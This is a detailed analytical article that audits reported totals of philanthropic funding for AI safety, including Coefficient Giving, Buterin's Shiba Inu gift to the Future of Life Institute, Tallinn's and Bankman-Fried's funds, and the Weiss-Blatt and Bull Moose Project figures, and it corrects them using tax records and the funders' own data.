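Much of the increase pays for expensive research. Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to ask for more computing power and for salaries high enough to compete with AI companies for staff. It also approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved that money 12 days after the first conversation, which suggests the total can now rise quickly.

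Some of the money goes to for-profit companies as investments. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would pass any shares it gets from investments in AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets. This policy partly addresses the complaint that safety donors stand to profit from AI, but it doesn't cover shares the donors hold themselves.

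### AI beside the funder's other causes

Coefficient and its predecessors have given away about $7 billion, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith's (2026) interview with Berger for the news outlet Semafor. According to TNW, that total covers giving since 2014. Most of the money went to causes other than AI, including malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare, scientific research and campaigns to build more housing.

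For the earlier years, a count from the forum LessWrong put the funder's AI safety grants since 2017 at $336 million, or about 12 percent of $2.8 billion. Longterm Wiki reproduces the count and gives the period as 2017 to 2024. The commitments of August 2026 alone were larger than $336 million.

Adding the later commitments to the old count puts AI's share of the $7 billion at roughly 15 to 27 percent. The low end assumes that the old count already includes all of 2024, and it counts only August from 2026. The high end assumes that the old count stopped before 2024 and that the total already included the full $1 billion for 2026. Using the whole $7 billion as a measure of AI safety funding would therefore overstate it by a factor of about four to seven.

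But AI's share of the funder's giving has been growing. It was roughly a quarter in 2024 and at most 35 percent in 2025, based on the funder's own AI total. In 2026 its AI giving reached about the size of its largest global health commitment, which is to GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities that save or improve lives at low cost. In July the funder raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). This would nearly double the total it had committed to them over the previous decade. So up to the end of 2025, the funder had probably given more to those recommendations alone than to AI safety.

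Coefficient called the increase a "one-off surge" that depended on extremely volatile assets, but four months later it promised much more. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) puts the three-year total for GiveWell at $4.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria. Coefficient hasn't announced a comparable sum for AI in those years, so AI's share could shrink again even if the AI budget keeps growing.

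### The $2 billion forecast

In early September 2026 Smith wrote, in an interview with Berger, that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion that year across all causes. TNW then attributed the figure to Berger and added that GiveWell accounted for roughly half of it. However, the figure is in Smith's own words, and Berger's quoted remark that Coefficient had already "spent more than twice as much as last year" suggests a higher one. The 2025 total was over $1 billion, so if Berger was counting the same way as in the March letter, Coefficient had passed $2 billion by late August.

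The funder's other announcements don't fit a $2 billion total either:

- GiveWell's recommendations: $1 billion
- AI safety: over $1 billion
- Biosecurity: over $150 million by September
- A fund to help poorer countries cope with cuts in health aid: $165 million

These come to more than $2.3 billion, not counting farm animal welfare, scientific research and housing. The health aid fund may pay out over several years, but the total is still above $2.1 billion without it. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced that the funder was expanding across that entire portfolio, so it was not cutting back elsewhere to make room.

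The most likely explanation is that the $2 billion and the other figures measure different things. The $1 billion for GiveWell is an allocation from which Coefficient funds grants as GiveWell recommends them. Reid reported that by 30 November, Coefficient had funded 30 of these grants in 2026, worth $373.4 million, or 37 percent of the allocation. In July, GiveWell forecast in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that its grantmaking from all donors would approach or perhaps exceed $1 billion that year. This also suggests that some of Coefficient's $1 billion would be granted after 2026.

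The GiveWell grants actually made, plus $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity, come to about $1.5 billion. A total of $2 billion is plausible, since it would leave nearly $500 million for everything else. Smith didn't explain how he arrived at the figure, and it may have been a round number that was already out of date.

An earlier forecast supports the second possibility. A June BusinessDay column, *The money is changing. Africa’s institutions should be ready for it*, reported from an interview with Berger that Coefficient expected its giving to grow by half in 2026, which would have meant about $1.5 billion. Adding the $825 million from the July decision on GiveWell brings the total to about $2.3 billion, close to the sum of the separate announcements.

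The disagreement affects any estimate of AI spending made by subtraction. Taking GiveWell's $1 billion from Smith's $2 billion leaves $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, animal welfare and all other causes. That would make the AI total look several hundred million dollars smaller than the funder's own forecast.

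## How much have the other large donors given?

Fortune (2025) names Vitalik Buterin, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, along with Moskovitz, as donors behind Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion. The best-known gift is the cryptocurrency Buterin gave to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups and their funders, puts it at $665.8 million. Weiss-Blatt later added the institute's $665 million to her total.

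### What was Buterin's gift worth?

The money came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators sent Buterin about half of all the tokens without asking, so that they could advertise the connection. The price soared in 2021, and his holding reached a paper value of more than $1 billion. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest*, reports that Buterin sold what he could, gave $50 million to GiveWell, and split the remaining tokens equally between the Future of Life Institute and CryptoRelief, which funded medical infrastructure in India and some of Buterin's own research projects. So the "$1 billion AI policy war chest" in the headline is about twice what the article supports.

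The paper value was unreliable because few people were buying Shiba Inu in bulk. A quoted price comes from recent trades, which may be small, and selling a huge block will push it down. Fortune (2021) reported that the price fell 33 percent after Buterin's donation for India of a tenth of the available coins. Buterin expected the institute to get only $10 million to $25 million for its half, but by his account it got roughly $500 million.

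The tax records are broadly consistent with his account. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, which reproduces figures from the institute's Form 990s, lists $670.5 million in contributions for 2021 and a $123.6 million loss on sales of assets. A charity records donated assets at their market value when it receives them, and records a loss separately if it later sells them for less. If the whole loss came from Buterin's tokens, they sold for about $542 million.

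The Future of Life Institute lost more of the money in 2022, when share and cryptocurrency prices both fell sharply. Its financial statements for that year show an investment loss of $150.8 million but don't separate cryptocurrency from other investments. Over the two years the losses came to about $274 million, or 41 percent of the headline figure.

The $665.8 million is therefore a fair statement of the tokens' market value on the day of the gift, but the institute never had that much to spend. A better figure from the same tax return is the institute's total revenue for 2021, which was $549.5 million after the loss on sales.

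It was still a very large sum for the institute, which had raised less than $14 million in its first seven years and spent only $469,000 in 2020. At the start of 2022 the institute had $537 million in net assets, so a critic who said then that it controlled more than half a billion dollars would have been right.

### Where did the money go?

| Future of Life Institute | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
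|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions received | $670.5m | $0.02m | $4.9m | $21.1m |
| Grants to other organisations | $13.4m | $372.7m | $9.2m | $7.3m |
| Own programmes and administration | $2.7m | $6.3m | $7.1m | $10.1m |
| Total spending | $16.1m | $379.0m | $16.3m | $17.4m |
| Net assets at year end | $537.1m | $11.6m | $1.2m | $5.1m |

The figure for 2021 grants comes from Intellispect, a database of nonprofit returns, and the institute's own costs for that year are its total spending minus those grants. Over four years, the institute spent about $26 million on its own programmes and administration, equal to 4 percent of the headline gift. That sum covers its staff, publicity and any lobbying it did itself.

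Just under half of the $379 million for 2022 went to two organisations that the institute had set up, so the total can give an exaggerated impression of its spending on AI safety. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* profile lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation, both described as related organisations. Cause IQ, another nonprofit database, also shows the Future of Life Foundation receiving $25.0 million in 2022.

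Little of this money had reached anyone outside the group, according to Lightcone's first tax return, which Siviq reproduces. Lightcone had no employees and reported no lobbying. Its four directors, including Tallinn and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, were all board members or officers of the institute. Its only grant in 2022 was $10 million to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which the giver can recommend grants later, so even that money may not have reached a working charity that year. Lightcone still held $147.7 million at the end of December.

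Kindora's list doesn't account for most of the other $185 million that the institute granted in 2022. If all of it went to independent charities working on AI, the institute gave them more that year than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024. If it went to more affiliates or donor-advised funds, much of it may have stayed unspent for years. This is the largest uncertainty about what Buterin's gift has paid for.

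Kindora also dates the Lightcone grant to 2025, although Lightcone reported exactly the same amount as income in 2022. Kindora puts the institute's annual giving at $207.1 million. Someone who relied on that profile would conclude that the institute had become one of the world's largest AI safety funders in 2025, when the figure mostly reflects transfers to its own affiliates three years earlier.

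The affiliates also make double counting easy. The institute, Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation together reported $858 million in contributions for 2021 and 2022. Nearly all of that can be traced to one gift that had brought in perhaps $540 million.

Some of the money seems to have returned to the institute and been recorded in its accounts a second time. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 show $21.1 million in donor contributions, of which $21.05 million was donated investments. But the institute's *Finances* page lists only $85,000 in income from individual and new donors that year and attributes the rest of its budget to its endowment. The institute itself had only $1.2 million in net assets at the start of the year, so most of that endowment must have been held elsewhere. Most likely, an affiliate such as Lightcone sent back some of Buterin's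 money as investments.

The 2023 accounts fit the same explanation. The institute received $4,874,714 in contributions, including $4.25 million of donated investments. The remaining $624,714 is exactly the 2023 income that InfluenceWatch attributes to the institute. If the investments came from affiliates, adding up the institute's contributions from 2021 to 2024 counts $25.3 million of Buterin's gift twice.

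### What did the institute spend it on?

The institute's *Finances* page breaks down the $17 million it spent in 2024. Grants to other organisations made up 49 percent, staff 20 percent, contractors and professional fees 13 percent, and media and outreach 11 percent. Most of the rest went on events and travel.

Some of the grants had little to do with AI. Kindora's list includes three grants totalling $8.3 million to the Improve the News Foundation, listed as funding truth-finding tools and a better "informational ecosystem". Another $1.1 million helped launch a biodiversity project, and $620,000 paid for university research into the consequences of nuclear war. So not all of the institute's budget can be counted as AI safety money.

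Buterin has criticised how the institute uses his money. In March 2026 he wrote on X that it had pivoted towards "cultural and political action", which was quite different from the plan he had supported. The institute had told him that advanced AI was approaching fast and that it needed to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. Buterin worried that its approach could lead to a ban on open-source AI and then to one favoured company dominating the world. He also praised some of its recent work, including a declaration on keeping AI under human control that was supported by both left and right.

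His complaint gives some support to people who call the institute a political organisation. Its marketing and communication costs also nearly doubled, from $961,000 in 2023 to $1.86 million in 2024, according to its accounts. But the amounts are far smaller than the headline gift. Malwa writes that the institute is "deploying hundreds of millions of dollars", yet it spent about $56 million from 2021 to 2024, excluding the 2022 grants. That description could be true only if it counts the 2022 transfers or if spending rose enormously after 2024.

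The dispute is also evidence that Buterin doesn't direct the institute's work. The institute says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and he had raised his concerns with it several times before he went public. Tallinn, by contrast, has been on the board since the institute was founded, and the institute names him as the one exception to its statement that donors don't influence its positions.

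### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In its grant rounds, advisers recommend recipients, and Tallinn and a few other donors pay for the grants. Some tallies credit the fund with giving $216 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a mid-2026 newsletter article, puts the figure at $150 million since 2019.

A total of $150 million over roughly seven and a half years averages $20 million a year, so the extra $66 million would be more than three years of giving at that rate. The fund may have grown quickly, as Coefficient Giving did, or the higher figure may include promises that the lower one leaves out.

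The lower figure isn't very reliable either. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives no source for it and makes mistakes with other sums. The article describes $336 million in one place as Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding since 2017, and in another as its giving to all causes since 2011. It also says the $37.8 billion pledged by Anthropic's founders is roughly seven times that amount, when it is more than 110 times as large. The two figures support only a range of $150 million to $216 million, and some of that money may not be for AI, since the fund also supports work on other threats to humanity's survival.

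Counting the fund and Tallinn as separate donors would count much of the same money twice. Smaller overlaps run between the other funders:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the Future of Life Institute $500,000, and Open Philanthropy gave it $1.9 million, according to the EA Forum's entry on the institute.
- Open Philanthropy's own database includes general support grants to the institute of between $100,000 and $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020.
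- The institute gave $161,865 to Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, for a fellowship programme for AI researchers.

These amounts are too small to affect a billion-dollar total much. A larger error would come from adding Longview Philanthropy, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits with $198 million for reducing AI risk. Longview advises other donors and passes on their money, so some of that sum may already be counted in the donors' own totals.

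Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is separate from his grants because the money bought shares. He led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million from him and other investors in May 2021.

The shares do raise a question about conflicts of interest. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety and consistently puts Anthropic first. But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, which suggests that it isn't simply doing its funder a favour. The article criticises SaferAI for not publishing a policy on disclosing conflicts of interest, and that criticism would be just as valid if Tallinn's grants were small.

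### Sam Bankman-Fried's grants and his Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried's money is the easiest to misdescribe, because his companies made both grants and investments in the same year. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, a column on the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) argues that much of Anthropic's original funding came from a round Bankman-Fried led. The column reproduces a post that puts the round at $580 million.

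Strom is right about the funding. FTX and its sister company supplied about $500 million of Anthropic's $580 million round. Anthropic had raised $124 million in an earlier round led by Tallinn, so Bankman-Fried's companies provided about 70 percent of the two rounds' total.

But this was a purchase of shares in Anthropic, an AI company, which could use the money to hire staff and to train and sell AI models. In 2024 the managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay its customers and other creditors. A list of donations to AI safety groups shouldn't include either the purchase price or the proceeds. Someone who considers Anthropic part of the AI safety lobby would still need to count its spending on lobbying rather than the money invested in it, since most of an AI company's capital pays for computing power and engineers.

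The donations went mainly through the FTX Future Fund. When it launched in February 2022, the fund said it could give away as much as $1 billion that year. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to grants and investments in fields including pandemic prevention and AI. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse ended about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. The fund operated for only about nine months, so it is unknown whether it would have kept giving at that rate. The estimate may also include grants that the fund had promised but not paid.

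Some recipients then had to give money back. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective-altruist organisations, agreed to repay about $27 million to the bankruptcy estate. Much of that money had nothing to do with AI, so subtracting all of it from the $32 million would be wrong. AI safety groups probably kept tens of millions of dollars from the Future Fund.

| Bankman-Fried's money | Amount | Is it a donation to AI safety? |
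|---|---|---|
| Future Fund's ambition for 2022 | Up to $1b | No, most of it never became grants |
| Future Fund's commitments by June 2022 | About $132m | Partly, since the total covers several causes and some investments |
| Estimated AI safety grants | About $32m | Yes, before any unpaid promises and repayments |
| Repayment by Effective Ventures | About $27m | No, this money went back to FTX's creditors |
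| Purchase of Anthropic shares | About $500m | No, this was an investment |
| Later sale of those shares | About $1.3b | No, the proceeds went to the bankruptcy estate |

Counting the share purchase as a donation would make Bankman-Fried's contribution to AI safety look more than 15 times larger than his estimated grants. None of these sums includes his political donations.

### Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences

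Macroscopic Ventures, formerly Polaris Ventures, is one of two other funders that sometimes appear in these lists. It makes grants and invests in companies, so its assets are a poor guide to its giving. Its best-known AI commitment is $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people.

Schmidt Sciences is the research charity of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. It pays for astronomy, climate science and biology as well as AI. Its AI2050 programme is a five-year, $125 million commitment, but it covers research on AI's benefits as well as its dangers. A separate programme on the science of AI safety began with $10 million. A list that includes AI2050 could therefore show a figure for Schmidt Sciences more than 12 times as large as a list that includes only the safety programme.

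## Are the half-billion, one-billion and three-billion totals right?

Weiss-Blatt's totals are mostly about right as measures of the money that a small group of donors has given or pledged for work on existential risk from AI. The half-billion total from 2023 and the billion-dollar total from 2025 are both reasonably accurate. A $1.6 billion total she published between them was too high, and more than a third of her newest total of nearly $3 billion was a forecast. The claim that the money bought propaganda has much less support.

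### From half a billion to $1.6 billion

The half-billion total appeared in *2023*, a year-end article that Weiss-Blatt wrote for the technology news site Techdirt. The total covers grants since 2014. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations and passes them on as grants. Weiss-Blatt took the amounts from the funders' websites and from public collections of donation data. She left out money for what she called near-term concerns, such as AI's effects on jobs, privacy and fairness.

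All four are grantmakers, so the total combines figures of the same kind. But it could count some money twice, because any Open Philanthropy grant to the Long-Term Future Fund would be counted again when that fund spent it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the half-billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives if donors had spent it on malaria, or one life per $5,000. His argument doesn't depend on whether the money paid for mathematicians or lobbyists, since neither prevents malaria. Most other arguments that cite the total do depend on what the money paid for.

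The article also missed Buterin's gift. It described the Future of Life Institute as almost 90 percent funded by Elon Musk, which had been badly out of date since 2021. Weiss-Blatt corrected this in an X post about the institute's $665 million, preserved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*. She wrote that adding this money brought the $500 million total closer to $1.1 billion, and a later total of $883 million closer to $1.5 billion. By December 2024, in Techdirt's *2024*, she put the total at $1.6 billion.

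An endnote to that article gives the two largest parts of the $1.6 billion and mentions that the Open Philanthropy part had been $735 million in an earlier calculation. If that calculation was the one behind the $883 million summary, the other grantmakers accounted for $148 million. The parts then add up to almost exactly her total:

| Part of the December 2024 total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, three grant categories | $780m |
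| Future of Life Institute | $665m |
| Other grantmakers (inferred) | $148m |
| Sum | $1,593m |

The first two amounts are too high. The $780 million includes Open Philanthropy's AI grants and everything it listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Weiss-Blatt considers these different names for the same thing. She has a point, because Open Philanthropy did put some AI field-building grants in those two categories, but neither is limited to AI.

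The institute's $665 million is a bigger problem. The endnote says that the institute converted its tokens into that sum, but the sale probably raised about $542 million. It is also a gift that the institute received, whereas the other amounts are grants that funders made. Adding them mixes money that the institute still held, or had moved to its own affiliates, with money that Open Philanthropy had already awarded to others.

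By the end of 2024 the institute had spent at most about $241 million on its own work and on grants to unaffiliated recipients. Using that figure instead of $665 million lowers the $1.6 billion total to about $1.17 billion. The affiliates may have made some grants of their own, which would raise the total.

### The three-billion total

Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 total is the sum of five amounts, which come to $2.879 billion:

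| Funder | Amount | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2,034m | Over $1 billion is a projection for 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute and its affiliates | $486.2m | Transfers between affiliates |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $216m | Another published figure is $150 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $112.4m | Includes projections |
| Schmidt Sciences | $30m | $20 million is an estimate |

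This list is more careful than Weiss-Blatt's earlier totals. Its figure for the institute is $179 million lower than the one she used in 2024. For Schmidt Sciences, she seems to have counted the AI safety programme but not the much larger AI2050. Longview Philanthropy has no separate row, which avoids some double counting. She also left out $868.4 million that would have brought the total to nearly $3.75 billion.

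The total still mixes past grants with expected ones. Subtracting the projection for Coefficient Giving and the estimate for Schmidt Sciences leaves at most $1.86 billion that was in place by the end of 2025.

How much more to take off depends on what is in the other rows. The institute's row may include the $187.6 million that it moved to its own affiliates, and Macroscopic's row mixes grants with projections. The table removes the largest amount that could be wrong at each step:

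| Step | Remaining total |
|---|---|
| Published total | $2,879m |
| Remove $1 billion projected for Coefficient Giving in 2026 | $1,879m |
| Remove $20 million estimated for Schmidt Sciences | $1,859m |
| Remove the institute's grants to its own affiliates | $1,671m |
| Remove all of Macroscopic's amount | $1,559m |
| Use the lower figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,493m |

The last three steps probably remove too much. For example, some of Macroscopic's money has certainly gone to real grants, and the $486.2 million may not include every transfer. A fair estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore between $1.5 billion and $1.86 billion.

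But Weiss-Blatt published her total in October 2026, and by then much of the projected money had been committed. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone. Adding that month brings the total to between $1.84 billion and $2.21 billion, and the other months of 2026 would raise it further. If Coefficient commits the $1 billion it expected for the year, the total at the end of December will be about $2.5 billion to $2.9 billion. So "nearly $3 billion" was premature as a total of money promised, though perhaps only by a few months. It will stay wrong for longer as a total of money spent, because many of the 2026 grants run for two or three years.

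### Checking the totals against the funder's own figures

Coefficient Giving's yearly figures allow a rough check of the older totals. Weiss-Blatt's amount for Coefficient is about $1.03 billion without the $1 billion projected for 2026. Coefficient says it committed $519 million to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 combined, which leaves about $515 million for all earlier years.

Her first total, from December 2023, was half a billion dollars for Open Philanthropy and three other funders. The FTX Future Fund made perhaps $32 million in AI safety grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would have added about $100 million by then if it gave $20 million a year from 2019. With these included, the total should have been nearly $650 million, so half a billion looks slightly low.

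This test starts from Weiss-Blatt's own amount for Coefficient Giving, so any mistake in that amount carries through to the result. It also depends on her and the funder counting the same grants. If the funder's yearly figures leave out policy grants that she includes, more of the money belongs to 2024 and 2025 and less to the earlier years. For instance, replacing the official $351 million for 2025 with the $400 million in the *AI safety funder bulletin* lowers the pre-2024 amount to $466 million.

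The LessWrong count of the funder's AI safety grants, $336 million from 2017 onwards, gives a lower total. If the count stopped before 2024, the four-funder total for December 2023 would be about $470 million. If it already included the $168 million committed in 2024, the total would be only about $300 million. Half a billion was a reasonable round number, near the middle of the resulting range of $300 million to $650 million.

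The meaning of the $336 million figure has changed as people repeated it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes it as money for "AI safety research focused on alignment", which makes the spending sound more technical than it was. The figure almost certainly comes from the LessWrong count, which covers the funder's AI safety grants in general, including money for training and policy work.

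The same test shows a larger discrepancy in the December 2024 total. Adding the $168 million for 2024 to the $515 million gives $683 million, almost $100 million less than the $780 million that Weiss-Blatt attributed to Open Philanthropy at the time. Her broad grant categories are the most likely reason. Using the lower amount reduces the already corrected total for the end of 2024 from $1.17 billion to about $1.07 billion.

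By November 2025 the figure in circulation was "more than $1 billion", from four donors. That was actually lower than what Weiss-Blatt had published 11 months earlier. It was also more accurate. The table adds up the lowest and highest figures for the organisations through which the four gave most of their money:

| Donor and organisation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz, through Coefficient Giving | $687m | $1,034m |
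| Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $150m | $216m |
| Buterin, through the Future of Life Institute | $56m | $241m |
| Bankman-Fried, through the FTX Future Fund | $32m | $32m |
| Sum | $925m | $1,523m |

The lowest figure for Coefficient assumes that the LessWrong count already included all of 2024. The lowest figure for the institute leaves out every grant it made in 2022. The figures also cover different periods, with those for Tallinn's fund running into 2026 and those for the institute stopping at the end of 2024. Even so, the total falls below $1 billion only if nearly every doubtful amount is set at its lowest value. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure was probably right, if it refers to money for the whole field.

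### How a funding total became a plot

An article in Fortune made the $1 billion figure famous and described it in three different ways. According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt said the donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk. Sacks spoke of "propaganda money" and claimed that Open Philanthropy's funding had bought a worldwide publicity campaign. The headline referred to a "$1 billion plot" to "brainwash you" and attributed the idea to Sacks.

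It isn't clear whether Sacks gave the number himself. Roytburg's source was a post on X in which Sacks pointed to Weiss-Blatt's research, and the article quotes only short phrases from him, none of which includes a dollar amount. Sacks may have given the number in a part of the post that the article doesn't quote, or Fortune may have added Weiss-Blatt's total to his accusation. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the same accusation in April 2026 without a dollar amount, saying he blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative consumer sentiment. It is safest to attribute the billion to Weiss-Blatt and the word "propaganda" to Sacks.

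The grants do not support the claim that a billion dollars went to propaganda. Technical research made up 39 percent of Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments in 2024 and 2025. Roytburg also reports that the funder paid for alignment research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the supposed propaganda money went to the AI industry.

Weiss-Blatt has found some grants that did pay for persuasion, or came close to it:

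- Open Philanthropy gave $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel that makes animated videos on many scientific subjects.
- It gave another $4.3 million to Rational Animations, a channel that told its audience it had discussed with the funder how to lead viewers into an "intellectual rabbit hole".
- The Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk, as Weiss-Blatt pointed out in a review of the documentary *The AI Doc*.

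These grants total $12.3 million, or about 1.2 percent of a billion. They are only her examples, and a full count of spending on public communication would be higher, but it would have to be about 80 times higher to justify the headline.

In the poll Sacks cited, 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This gap can't show what effect the grants had, because the two countries differ in too many other ways, including what their media are allowed to publish.

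Weiss-Blatt's own method further weakens Sacks's argument. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss rather than the dangers that the billionaires talk about, though he offered no survey. If he is right, Americans' main worries were largely ones that Weiss-Blatt had deliberately excluded when she first added up the grants. Warnings about extinction could still have made people more suspicious of AI in general, so Sacks's theory is possible, but he hadn't shown that it was true.

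Open Philanthropy didn't dispute the $1 billion figure in the reply that Fortune printed. Its spokesperson praised the technology and said that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared the organization's concern about the risks. The reply didn't include the amount spent on public communication, which would have been the most useful number.

### Was the movement built from the top down?

Weiss-Blatt's larger argument is that AI safety only looks like a broad movement. She says a few billionaires fund hundreds of organisations, which repeat one another's warnings and appear to be independent.

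Her totals support the part about money. Coefficient Giving accounts for 71 percent of the October 2026 total, or 56 percent without the projections for Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences. Few political causes of this size depend so heavily on one funder. If Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds about AI, many of these groups would have to shrink or close.

Weiss-Blatt goes further in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, arguing that effective altruism's founders planned the turn to AI from the beginning and used global poverty to attract recruits. Her evidence is mostly old posts from the movement's own forums. In 2015, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that supporters should be "kind of quiet" about AI risk in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted aid to Africa to be the movement's public face. She also cites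 a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who concluded that the movement told newcomers about poverty while its core members cared more about AI.

The posts show that some influential people wanted to play down their interest in AI, and several members complained about this at the time. The posts are weaker evidence of a plan to deceive. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that newcomers often started with poverty and then found the arguments about existential risk convincing, which could simply describe people changing their minds. In 2019 a guide for members advised them to mention a range of causes so that nobody would feel misled.

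The $4.5 billion that Coefficient Giving has promised to GiveWell's recommendations also makes it hard to believe that global poverty was only bait for recruits.

The order of events also counts against her account. Campos and Schiff, in *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, date the first organised work on these risks to the early 2000s. Effective altruism took shape as a movement about a decade later, and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only in 2016. The donors found people who already held these beliefs and paid for many more to join them. But the whole field spent only about $9 million in 2017, so most of its growth came after this funding began.

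Weiss-Blatt herself has described one exception, Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area protest group that has repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. It had four full-time members, about 15 part-time volunteers and no big donor. Its demands were among the most extreme in the movement. It proposed life imprisonment for anyone who exceeded a limit on computing power that dozens of existing models had already passed.

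## Where do the $43 billion and $5.2 billion figures come from?

The Bull Moose Project published *The $43 Billion Machine* in late April 2026, according to the Bull Moose Project's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). More than 86 percent of the report's total is money that nobody has given away yet. The rest covers years of grants for many causes, along with donations to political campaigns. The report's summary allows this breakdown:

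| Part of the total | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders | $37.8b | 86.5% |
| Coefficient Giving's grants | $3.9b | 8.9% |
| Political giving | $0.6b | 1.4% |
| Everything else, by subtraction | about $1.4b | 3.2% |
| Sum | $43.7b | 100% |

The last three rows make up the $5.9 billion that the donors have "deployed", assuming that figure includes the political giving. If it doesn't, the unexplained part is about $2 billion.

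### What is in the $5.9 billion?

The $3.9 billion covers grants by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, for every cause it supports. Its database listed $461,069 for a group that runs a fellowship in European technology policy, $300,000 for farm animal welfare in Peru, and $55,000 for a charity called Animal Nepal.

The $3.9 billion figure is probably too low as a total for all causes. According to Berger's interview with Semafor, the funder had given about $7 billion by September 2026, including roughly $2 billion that year, which leaves about $5 billion for earlier years. The Bull Moose Project may have missed some grants because the funder doesn't publish all of them.

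Moskovitz, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Bankman-Fried and others gave the more than $611 million in political donations. Moskovitz gave $135 million, or 22 percent. Hastings joined Anthropic's board in 2025, which helps explain why he is on the list.

Much of Moskovitz's political money went towards defeating Donald Trump. In September 2016 he and Tuna promised $20 million to help Hillary Clinton and other Democrats, which was set to make them the technology industry's biggest donors that election. Mount (2016) quoted their reasons, which included the other side's positions on immigration. Four years later Moskovitz spent more than $50 million to help elect Joe Biden. The two sums equal more than half of the $135 million, and both predate Anthropic.

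The summary doesn't explain the remaining $1.4 billion. Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants and the FTX Future Fund's early commitments could account for most of it, since they total about $1 billion at their headline values. But the summary names neither Buterin nor Tallinn. The $1.4 billion could also include FTX's $500 million purchase of Anthropic shares, although that was an investment.

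There are two places where the same money could appear twice:

- The summary describes the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute as part of the donors' infrastructure. If the $1.4 billion includes what such groups spent, it repeats some of Coefficient Giving's grants. The Center for AI Safety alone received four grants worth about $12.5 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022).
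- Moskovitz's $135 million appears to be part of the $611 million, although the summary also mentions it separately. A reader who added up every figure in the summary would count it twice.

Neither problem would change the total much unless the $1.4 billion is mostly the groups' own budgets. The summary also names the Tides Foundation and Arabella Advisors, which have handled money for many progressive causes, so counting their budgets would add a lot of money unrelated to AI.

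By the end of 2025, AI safety grants totaled between $687 million (the lowest estimate for Coefficient Giving alone) and $1.86 billion (the highest for all the large funders). They therefore probably account for 12 to 32 percent of the $5.9 billion and 2 to 4 percent of the $43 billion headline figure. These percentages exclude grants from the first months of 2026 and any political donations the donors made because of AI.

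### What did Anthropic's founders promise?

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, estimated what those pledges might be worth. Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The article started from investors' $380 billion valuation of Anthropic in February and a Forbes estimate that each co-founder owned about 1.8 percent of the company.

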